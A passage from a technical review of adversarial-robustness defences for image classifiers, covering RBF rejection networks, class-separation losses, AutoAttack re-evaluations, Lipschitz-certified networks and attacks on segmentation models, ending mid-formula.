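Evaluators usually decide first how much performance a defence may lose on clean images, then compare defences at that level. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) reports accuracy at a 95% true-positive rate, meaning that the threshold accepts 95% of the inputs it should. Habib Zadeh and colleagues set the threshold so that their network correctly labelled 98% or 95% of clean MNIST images, counting refusals as errors. Without rejection, their network labelled 99.2% correctly, compared with 99.1% for a softmax network with the same feature extractor.

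### Results on handwritten digits

They attacked the first 100 MNIST test images using Foolbox, a library of attacks, with its default settings. For each image they tried all nine wrong digits as targets, and an attack counted as successful only if the network accepted the image as the target digit. The table gives the average number of the nine targets reached per image. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the successful iterative attacks.

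| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Distortion (iterative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.1% | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.050 |
| Softmax, trained with noise | 99.1% | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.102 |
| Deep-RBF | 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.175 |
| Deep-RBF | 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.178 |
| Deep-RBF, trained with noise | 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.213 |
| Deep-RBF, trained with noise | 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.230 |

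The attacks were clearly weak, so the low success rate in the bottom row, about three in 900 attempts, is not strong evidence of robustness. On the undefended softmax network, the iterative attack reached only about one target in nine, and single-step FGSM did better. FGSM also beat the iterative attack on the network in the bottom row, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of masked gradients. It could equally mean that the default step sizes or step counts were poor.

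Without added noise, and with the looser threshold, attacks on the RBF network reached nearly four times as many targets as attacks on the softmax network, though the perturbations were much larger. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the RBF network more vulnerable, and the iterative attack fooled it on 99% of the images at the 98% setting and on 70% at the 95% setting.

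Habib Zadeh and colleagues also point to the network's low confidence in the successful adversarial images, which in one case was lower than its confidence in clean images by a factor of about 10¹¹⁶. In their probabilistic version, confidence is roughly e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance, so this factor implies a distance of about 267. For the margin they used, λ = 550, their formula gives a rejection threshold of about 275. The images were therefore just inside the accepted region, and the network mislabeled them.

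A stronger attack, L-BFGS, often reached its target, but it had to change the images by 0.116 on the noise-trained RBF network at the 98% setting, compared with 0.075 on the noise-trained softmax network. The same attack also started from 200 images of random grey noise, which a rejecting classifier should refuse. Getting the RBF network to accept them as digits took an average change of 0.089, about nine times as much as the softmax network needed. Some of the resulting images showed a faint outline of the target digit, which suggests that the RBF network had learned something closer to the shape of digits. All of these experiments used MNIST, whose digits have unusually simple outlines.

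### Attacking the label and the threshold together

Distance-based rejection relies on adversarial images lying far from every class, but measurements inside networks suggest that they often don't. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) followed attacked images through successive layers and found that they moved closer to the wrongly predicted class in almost all cases. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) used PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3 to attack a network that classifies digits by their distance to learned prototypes. One attacked image of a 2 ended up nearest to a prototype of a 0, at a distance of only 0.94. Across the attacked images, distances to the correct class and to the nearest wrong class had almost the same distribution.

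An ordinary untargeted attack can miss such images because it only lowers the score of the correct class. In Habib Zadeh and colleagues' untargeted tests, the classifier rejected most of the distorted images. Their targeted attacks were a fairer test, since moving an image towards a chosen class also brings it within that class's threshold. AutoAttack alone doesn't solve the problem, because it searches for any wrong label and may return an image that the classifier would reject.

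*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack that takes rejection into account, and Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, used the same approach. With s for the class scores and y for the correct class, the attacker looks for an image x′ within the budget that minimises

s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′), over every class j except y and the reject class

The attack leaves out the reject class, so its search moves towards a label that the system will accept. It also continues after the label changes, which pushes the image further into the wrong class.

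FADER places small RBF networks on the internal features of a trained classifier, replacing the support vector machines with Gaussian units used in earlier detectors. In the single-layer version, this cut the stored prototypes from 736 to 10 on MNIST and from 5,257 to 100 on CIFAR-10. When Crecchi and colleagues attacked the multilayer support vector version, the search often got stuck in rejected regions where the gradient was almost zero. They avoided this by computing the gradient on a copy with wider Gaussians. An attacker could do much the same against the radial basis mapping block.

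They set the threshold to refuse 10% of clean images and used L2 attack budgets of up to 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell more slowly with the detectors than without them, and the small RBF networks did about as well as the support vector machines. But as the budget grew, the attacked images moved into another class's region and the detectors accepted them, as in the last row of the three-class example. On MNIST, black-box attackers unaware of the defence overshot that region at the largest budgets, and most detectors began refusing more of their images again.

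Accuracy rose at the smallest attack budgets. Crecchi and colleagues explain that slight changes push images into empty regions, where the detector rejects them. Their scoring may add to the effect, because it counts a rejection as an error on a clean image but as a success on an image the attacker has changed even slightly.

A rejection rule can still help when an attack targets the classifier and the rejector together. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* tested its rejection module against attacks of this kind using five different losses, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the module outperformed the alternatives. However, the module uses the network's confidence, so the result doesn't directly apply to rejection based on distance from RBF centres.

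### Replacing unfamiliar patches

Some defences try to repair an unfamiliar image before classifying it. They assume that natural images occupy a thin, curved region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation may push an image off the manifold, and these defences use a generative network to try to move it back. This requires a good model of all natural images, which is hard to obtain for anything more complicated than digits.

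Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, model only patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Their RBF-CNN has an RBF layer in which each filter has a mean patch μ and a width σ. The filter gives a patch z the score

s = −log(√(2π) σ) − ‖z − μ‖² / 2σ²

The filters are fitted to clean patches before the classifier is trained. The procedure starts with one filter, assigns each patch to the filter with the highest score, and creates a new filter when no score is high enough. It then updates each filter's mean and width from its assigned patches, and repeats. This produced 24 filters for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10.

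A second layer rebuilds the image. It passes each score through a sigmoid, multiplies the result by 25, takes the exponential and normalises, which gives one weight per filter. Each new patch is the weighted sum of the filters' mean patches plus random noise, and the layer averages patches where they overlap. An ordinary convolutional network then classifies the rebuilt image, averaging over ten runs with different noise.

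Nandy and colleagues argue that a small perturbation barely changes the scores, so the rebuilt image stays nearly the same. How small it has to be depends on σ. Suppose σ is 0.3 and every pixel of an MNIST patch differs from the mean by 0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise each difference to 0.4, which lowers the score by 7.5. With the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031, the score for a patch of 27 colour values drops by about 1.1. The weights can also saturate. If two filters have sigmoid outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, the first gets about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of the second, and small changes to the patch then have little effect on the output or the gradient.

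They trained one version on clean images only. The other version's training also included random noise and perturbations from a single round of PGD on the training images, which is a limited form of adversarial training. The table gives each network's accuracy under the strongest single attack they report for it.

| Data and budget | RBF-CNN, clean training | RBF-CNN, noisy training | Network from Mądry and colleagues |
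|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 39.4% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| MNIST, L2 2 | 64.2% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| MNIST, L1 15 | 69.9% | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46.6% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1 | 45.2% | 54.5% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 20 | 55.5% | 61.9% | 34.5% |

The RBF-CNN's clean accuracy was about 99.5% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained their network only for L∞ attacks, so its lower L1 and L2 scores are unsurprising. Training the RBF-CNN with noise on CIFAR-10 took 9.5 hours, compared with 68 hours for full adversarial training. On MNIST under L∞, the noisy training accounts for 49 of the 88 points, and no control network had the same training without the RBF layer.

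Nandy and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that combines backward pass differentiable approximation with an average over 50 noise samples, using the noise-free reconstruction to compute gradients. This attack was needed because white-box PGD left 78.3% accuracy on the clean-trained MNIST network, while PGD perturbations made on an undefended network left only 39.6%. This gap strongly suggests masked gradients, although the paper argues from pictures of the gradients that there is no masking. The adaptive attack left 39.4%, almost the same as the transferred perturbations.

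The adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 was probably too weak, because it left the noise-trained network with 49.8% accuracy under L∞, while a Carlini and Wagner attack that ignored the noise left it with 46.2%. With the noise switched off at test time, the Carlini and Wagner attack left 20.9%. More than half of the reported robustness therefore depends on random noise. The obvious next test is to average the Carlini and Wagner loss over many noise samples, but Nandy and colleagues didn't report this test or use AutoAttack.

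Better evidence for the reconstruction comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a proof guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change it. On CIFAR-10, at a length of 0.25, smoothing certified correct labels for 10.2% of images with an undefended network, 37.2% with the clean-trained RBF-CNN and 47.2% with the noise-trained one. The first two networks were trained only on clean images, so the 27-point gain doesn't depend on adversarial training or on the quality of an attack. The gain applies to the smoothed classifier and to perturbations a quarter as long as those in the L2 attacks.

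The MNIST certificates are less informative because the tests used noise of 0.3 for the noise-trained network and 0.2 for the others. At an L2 length of 1, the noise-trained network scored 89.2% and the others zero, but with 50,000 noisy copies and noise of 0.2, the method can't certify a length much above 0.7 for any network.

### Prototype networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

RBF output layers have returned in networks meant to explain their decisions by comparing an image with learned prototypes. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) shows that many of these networks are RBF classifiers on top of a deep feature extractor. This helps explain why they often detect unfamiliar inputs. In a network with ten classes, for instance, an input far from every prototype makes all ten Gaussian outputs close to zero,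 and a softmax then gives each class a probability of about 10%.

Saralajew and colleagues also prove robustness guarantees, but only for shallow RBF classifiers, which measure distances in input space. When a deep network extracts features first, a guarantee about distances between features doesn't limit how far a small change to the image can move those features.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) replaces the single weight on each connection with a learned curve, then adds up the curves' outputs. The original design builds the curves from splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces, while variants such as Fast-KAN and RBF-KAN use Gaussian radial functions. Each Gaussian depends on one number rather than on the distance from a whole feature vector to a class centre, so these variants have no built-in way to recognise an unfamiliar image.

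In *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) attacked both Gaussian variants of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, RBF-KAN and Fast-KAN, on MNIST. Ten steps of MIM with a perturbation budget of 32/255, less than half the usual 0.3, succeeded on 99.9% of images for RBF-KAN and 100% for Fast-KAN, so the Gaussians alone evidently gave no protection.

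Wang and colleagues mainly studied how well attacks transfer between networks. Perturbations made on Fast-KAN with the same attack fooled RBF-KAN only 11.5% of the time and an ordinary network 4.9% of the time. The researchers then designed an attack that also uses gradients from a specially trained ordinary network, which raised the success rates to 46.0% and 86.1%. Poor transfer can therefore be due to a weak attack. This also matters for the deep-RBF networks, because Habib Zadeh and colleagues found that FGSM images made on a softmax network fooled their noise-trained network at the 95% setting only 0.55% of the time.

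Studies conflict on whether KANs are more robust than ordinary networks, according to the review in *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026). Its benchmark covers three spline-based image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, their accuracy under 100-step PGD with three restarts was 2% to 8% after ordinary training and 37% to 55% after adversarial training. One of the tests is called "adaptive PGD", but it only averages three gradient samples, which makes no difference for a network without randomness. Neither Meymani and Razavi-Far nor Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack.

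## Pushing classes apart in feature space

A radial basis output layer labels an image by its distance from each class. Changing only the training loss can encourage the same kind of separation in an ordinary network, so that images of the same class end up close together in feature space and different classes end up far apart. The network takes no extra computation to run and, unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't require attacks during training.

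### Centres that move during training

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that perturbations succeed mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss gives each class a centre, which moves during training. For an image with features f and correct class y, with wⱼ for the centre of class j and k for the number of classes, the loss is

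L_PC = ‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ ( ‖f − wⱼ‖ + ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ), summed over the wrong classes j

The term ‖f − w_y‖ pulls the image towards the centre of its class. Inside the sum, ‖f − wⱼ‖ pushes it away from the other centres, and ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ pushes the centres themselves apart. The aim is for each class to fill a non-overlapping ball around its own centre.

Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 4 on a line, and an image of the class at 0 has the feature 1. Its loss is 1 − (3 + 4) = −6. If the network doubles every feature and every centre, the loss falls to 2 − (6 + 8) = −12, although only the scale has changed. Scaling up further lowers the loss without limit.

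Mustafa and colleagues add the new loss to cross-entropy and apply it at several depths. In their ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, it acts on two intermediate stages and the last hidden layer. They train for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 with both losses. In their tests, accuracy under PGD was 27.2% with the loss in all three places, 13.6% with it only at the last hidden layer, and 0.01% with it only at the first stage. Using it only at the first stage also cut clean accuracy to 74.3%.

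These figures are for an L∞ budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 90.5%. With PGD images added to the training set, clean accuracy was 91.9% and accuracy under PGD was 46.7%. The rise in clean accuracy is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers it. The network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% in the same comparison.

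The attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it had little room to recover from a step in the wrong direction. Still, the defence passed the usual checks for masked gradients. Iterative attacks were stronger than single-step ones, white-box attacks were stronger than perturbations made on another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the combined training loss instead of cross-entropy alone, and the result hardly changed.

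### Centres fixed in advance

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, drop cross-entropy altogether. They choose the class centres before training and never move them. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss is half the squared distance from an image's features z to the centre μ_y of its class:

L_MMC = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

All centres lie at the same distance from the origin, 10 in the main experiments, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three centres in a plane would be 120° apart. Ten centres in a space with enough dimensions are all about 96° apart, so at radius 10 the distance between any two is 14.9. Because the centres can't move, the network can't lower its loss by enlarging the whole arrangement.

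Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust training needs many more images than ordinary training. Pang and colleagues designed this loss to make better use of the images they had, by packing each class so tightly in feature space that every image has enough close neighbours. Cross-entropy spreads the images of a class thinly, because it depends only on differences between logits and so keeps falling as features move outwards. However, the neighbours are features of clean images, and having many of them nearby doesn't determine where a perturbed image will land.

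On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-32 had an accuracy of 92.7% on clean images and 24.8% under 50 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. The same network trained with cross-entropy had 3.6% under this attack. Choosing the centres at random gave 18.4%, so on these figures most of the gain came from the tight clusters and the rest from the optimal spacing.

They also combined both losses with adversarial training. Training against untargeted attacks kept accuracy at 55.0% with MMC and 53.9% with cross-entropy. Training against targeted attacks kept it at 53.5% with MMC and 47.8% with cross-entropy.

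### What better attacks found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks trained with each of these losses. The table also includes an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed specifically for MMC. All results are for CIFAR-10 with L∞ perturbations of at most 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Adversarial training | Clean | Claimed under attack | After re-evaluation | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
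| Prototype conformity | Not stated | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.28% | AutoAttack |
| MMC | No | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.00% | AutoAttack |
| MMC | No | n/a | 24% | under 0.5% | Attack on each class centre |
| MMC | Yes | 80.9% | 55.0% | 43.5% | AutoAttack |
| Network from Mądry and colleagues | Yes | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | AutoAttack |

Better optimisation accounted for most of the drop in accuracy for the prototype conformity defence. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in the original tests, reduced accuracy to 8.2% in 100 steps. Switching to AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss reduced it to 1.1%, and FAB reduced it to 0.7%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 33.9%. The network's gradients were therefore useful for finding adversarial examples, and the original ten-step attack had stopped too early. This also explains how the defence could pass the checks for masked gradients.

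The re-tested prototype network was probably the version without adversarial training. Its claimed accuracy of 32.3% is close to the 32.6% originally reported for that version under the basic iterative method, and far from the 46.0% reported with adversarial training. However, neither its clean accuracy nor its claimed accuracy exactly matches a figure in the original tests. If it was the version without adversarial training, these results include no published re-test of the 46.7% claimed for the adversarially trained version.

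Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed almost completely against MMC without adversarial training, leaving 89.5% accuracy, but the same optimiser with the targeted DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0.00%. The difference comes from the geometry of the centres. If each logit is minus the squared distance to a centre, an image exactly at its own centre has a logit of 0 for the correct class and about −222 for each of the others. Tramèr and colleagues found similar values in the trained network, with the largest logit near 0 and the rest near −200. Gaps this large make the cross-entropy gradient underflow to zero but don't affect the DLR loss.

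Underflow was only part of the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and used the network's own decision rule, which picks the class with the nearest centre. Minimising ‖z − μᵢ‖² for each wrong class i in turn brought accuracy below 0.5%.

They write that the original paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues do describe an adaptive attack. Its untargeted version moved the features as far as possible from the correct centre, and its targeted version moved them towards a wrong one. Moving the features further from the correct centre doesn't always make an attack more successful. If they move 10 units straight outwards, away from the origin, the MMC loss rises to 50, but the correct centre is still the nearest. Moving them 7.5 units towards another centre gives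 a loss of only 28 but changes the label. An attack that maximises the loss may therefore use all of its allowed perturbation to move the features in the wrong direction.

The targeted version used the same distance as the successful attack but still left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The main difference seems to be the number of targets. An attack that fails to move an image towards one wrong centre may succeed with one of the other eight, and Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as robust only if the attack failed for every target.

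MMC with adversarial training kept 43.5% accuracy, so it is not broken in the same sense. But this is 11.5 points below the claimed accuracy and no better than the network from Mądry and colleagues, which uses ordinary adversarial training and has higher clean accuracy. Under PGD, the MMC network had scored only 1.1 points higher than Pang and colleagues' own control, an adversarially trained network with cross-entropy. Nobody appears to have run AutoAttack on that control, so it is unknown whether MMC adds anything to adversarial training.

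In the original results with targeted adversarial training, doubling the attack budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the cross-entropy network's accuracy from 47.8% to 16.0%, but the MMC network's only from 53.5% to 45.1%. Such a small drop is a warning sign, because it suggests that the attack was failing to use the extra budget.

Croce and Hein also tested a defence based on distances between features that held up better, a 2019 network by Mao and colleagues. It combined adversarial training with metric learning, which trains the distances between images' features directly. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 47.4%, which is 3.4 points above the network from Mądry and colleagues. The two networks come from different groups, so part of that margin may not be due to metric learning. However, Mao and colleagues' method does apply its distances to perturbed images as well as clean ones.

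Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, built on MMC by changing the training images. They projected the images onto the directions in which natural images vary most, then added random noise in the remaining directions so that the network would learn to ignore them. They report robustness close to that of adversarial training, with much higher clean accuracy. The combination needs to be tested with AutoAttack and with an attack on each centre before this claim is very convincing, because MMC alone had looked robust under PGD and then fell to zero.

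### Why separated clusters are not enough

Without adversarial training, the prototype and MMC losses depend only on where the network places clean images, not on how far a perturbation can move them.

Mustafa and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on λ, the furthest that any perturbation within the budget can move an image's features. If the features of two images from different classes are more than 2λ apart, the regions an attacker can reach from each don't overlap, so a boundary between them could keep both labels correct. The argument holds if the network's actual boundary runs between those regions. But the training loss has no term for λ, and the experiments don't measure it.

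The MMC results give a rough idea of how large λ can be. The boundary between two centres lies 7.45 units from each. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 limits a perturbation's L2 length to 1.74. If an image's features start at their centre, an attack can therefore succeed only if the network stretches the perturbation by a factor of at least 4.3.

The radial basis mapping inside a convolutional network is another example, since its designers had measured tighter clusters of MNIST digits. Croce and Hein re-tested an MNIST network with this mapping using AutoAttack, without adapting the attack to the Gaussian units. With a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell from a claimed 64.25% to 0.00%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 30.5%, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and Square Attack each reduced it to zero. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and the fact that it beat the white-box Auto-PGD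 with cross-entropy is a sign of masked gradients. The re-test didn't cover the mapping's chest X-ray and skin lesion networks.

### From a gap to a guarantee

The missing quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If z(x) is the vector of logits for an image x, and L is the Lipschitz constant under the L2 norm, then for every perturbation δ

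‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

Let m be the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. To change the label, an attacker must close the gap between the correct class y and some wrong class j, which is at least m. Suppose the perturbation changes z_y by a and z_j by b. The gap between them then changes by a − b, and for any two numbers

|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²)

The square root √(a² + b²) can't exceed the distance that the whole logit vector moves, which is at most L‖δ‖. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. As long as this is less than m, the label can't change, which gives a certified radius of

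r = m / (√2 L)

No perturbation with an L2 length below r can change the label. The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the attacker lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount. For example, changing each by 0.5 in this way closes a gap of 1 but moves the logit vector only 0.71.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) derives its certificate similarly. A two-class network with a single output f(x), whose sign is the label, has a certified radius of |f(x)|/K, where K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. For more classes, the paper pairs the correct class with every other class, treats each pair as a two-class problem, and takes the smallest radius. With f = z_y − z_j, K is at most √2 L, which gives the formula above.

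A network with m = 1 for some image and L = 1 has a certified radius of 1/1.41 = 0.71 for that image. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises both m and L to 10, so the gap between the classes is ten times larger but the radius is 10/14.1, which is still 0.71. A gap is therefore meaningful only in relation to L, and the same is true of a distance between clusters.

A network's slope near most images can be far below L, because L covers the worst case over all possible inputs. Measurements near real images still support the idea that sensitivity matters. Li and colleagues compared the average gradient size of each of eight ImageNet networks with the size of the smallest L2 perturbations they could find. The reciprocal of the gradient size accounted for 90% of the variation in perturbation size between networks. The share of the gradient lying in the 400 directions in which natural images vary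 most accounted for 94%. They conclude that the gradient's direction matters more than its size, and they object that limiting the Lipschitz constant also suppresses slopes the network needs to tell classes apart. The difference between 90% and 94% is weak evidence that direction matters more, because the study covered only eight networks, two of which were adversarially trained and far more robust than most of the rest.

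### Building the limit into the layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, but an upper bound is easy to find by multiplying the constants of its layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU's constant is 1.

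For an ordinary network, this product is usually too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, so even a logit gap of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.002. The bound can also be much larger than the true constant. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave every distance unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4.

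Orthogonal matrices solve both problems. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, as is that of a stack of such matrices. The network can't increase its certified radius by scaling up its features, so training has to widen the gap at a fixed scale. The class separation losses don't impose this constraint.

Mustafa and colleagues describe Parseval networks, an early version of this idea, as restricting the Lipschitz constant of each layer. Training nudges the weight matrices back towards orthogonality, so the limit holds only approximately. A certificate requires an exact limit, or at least a reliable upper bound.

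Later designs therefore use re-parameterisation, in which the optimiser adjusts unrestricted parameters and a formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix each time the network runs. One such formula is the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where I is the identity matrix and A is skew-symmetric, meaning that entries mirrored across the diagonal are negatives of each other. For example, if A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the result is a rotation by 90°. In 2021, Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform to convolutions, after using a Fourier transform to turn each convolution into many small matrix products. The same year, Singla and Feizi used the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is also orthogonal, and approximated it with the first terms of its series.

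Some layers guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without being exactly orthogonal. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), from 2022, rescale an unconstrained weight matrix by an amount computed from its entries. According to Hu and colleagues, layers of this kind become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. LiResNet instead estimates each block's constant during training and penalises the product of these constants.

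LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself, rather than re-parameterising it, and changes it only by small rotations. At each training step, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies the matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. Because each step is small, the identity and the next two to four terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. Small errors still build up, so the optimiser replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

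The network also has to combine information from different positions without stretching distances. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position in each direction, and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation function that takes the absolute value of some channels. Taking absolute values never increases the distance between two numbers, so the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

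They chose shifts partly because attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. The same problem would make it hard to obtain such a certificate for the non-local modules used elsewhere as defences.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, emphasises that a certificate takes only one forward pass. Randomised smoothing needs many passes for each image.

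LipNeXt and BRONet appear to have the best published results from this period. BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections. The table gives L2 budgets on the scale from 0 to 1. "Generated images" means that training also used pictures from a diffusion model.

| Data and network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
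| CIFAR-10, BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (64 million parameters) | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (256 million) | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (512 million) | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt (512 million) | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
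| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt (256 million) | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

A clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 is about what the undefended ResNet-32 achieved in Pang and colleagues' tests, so a guarantee no longer has to reduce accuracy much on that dataset. Much of the improvement comes from the generated images. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. An older AOL network still has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255, higher than any of the networks trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

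The largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters and was trained separately on ImageNet for two budgets. The network trained for a budget of 36/255 has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the one trained for a budget of 1 has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. At the budget of 1, the earlier LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy. At 36/255, BRONet with generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy with only 86 million parameters. LipNeXt's advantage there is slight, although it used no generated images and has better clean accuracy.

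The proofs assume exact arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and its matrices drift slightly from orthogonality between corrections, so the certificates depend on the final matrices being as close to orthogonal as the calculation assumes.

### How large are the certified budgets?

The certified budgets are much smaller than those in most tests with attacks. A budget of 36/255 is an L2 length of 0.14, and 108/255 is 0.42. Croce and Hein used an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where the best of their five networks had an accuracy of 91.1% on clean images and 72.9% under attack. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is lower, at 55.8% for the slightly smaller budget of 0.42. But if the certificate is correct, no attack within that budget can reduce this figure, while a better attack could reduce the 72.9%.

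The difference is greater for the usual L∞ budget. Covering every L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. A certified L2 radius of 36/255 covers only L∞ perturbations of up to about 0.65 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. It still guarantees that the label won't change under some larger changes to a few pixels, such as a change of up to 36 steps in a single colour value.

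On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used an L2 budget of 3, which reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 55.3% to 28.3%. The largest certified L2 budget in the LipNeXt experiments is 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a certificate would need an L2 radius of about 6.1 to cover the common L∞ budget of 4/255.

The networks from the MMC and prototype experiments have no certificates at any budget, so their near-zero accuracies at 8/255 can't be compared directly with LipNeXt's results. Hu and colleagues report clean and certified accuracy in their main comparisons, not accuracy under attack. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at 8/255 would show how much robustness remains beyond the certified radius.

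Lipschitz limits also work for segmentation, where each pixel has its own logit gap and therefore its own certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) constrains networks based on DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, by re-parameterising their weights to stay close to orthogonal. It compares its certificates with those from randomised smoothing, and uses attacks to measure the gap between the guaranteed limits and the damage an attacker can do.

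## What survives stronger attacks on segmentation

Certificates for segmentation are new, so most of the evidence about robust segmentation comes from attacks. Many researchers have used attacks designed for classifiers and averaged the loss over all pixels. These attacks can stall on a segmentation network even when the gradients are accurate. Several adversarially trained networks that had looked robust score zero under attacks designed for segmentation.

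### Why misclassified pixels dominate

An attack on a classifier succeeds once the label changes, but in segmentation some pixels change label early and the attack has to continue until the others change too. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why cross-entropy is a poor loss to maximise at this stage. If p is the probability of the correct class at a pixel, the derivative of that pixel's loss with respect to the correct logit is −(1 − p). This is close to zero for a pixel that the network labels correctly with high confidence, and close to −1 for one that it gets badly wrong. Following the summed gradient therefore mostly increases the loss at pixels that are already mislabelled, which doesn't cause any more pixels to be mislabelled.

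Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, give the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss over correct pixels) + λ · (loss over wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

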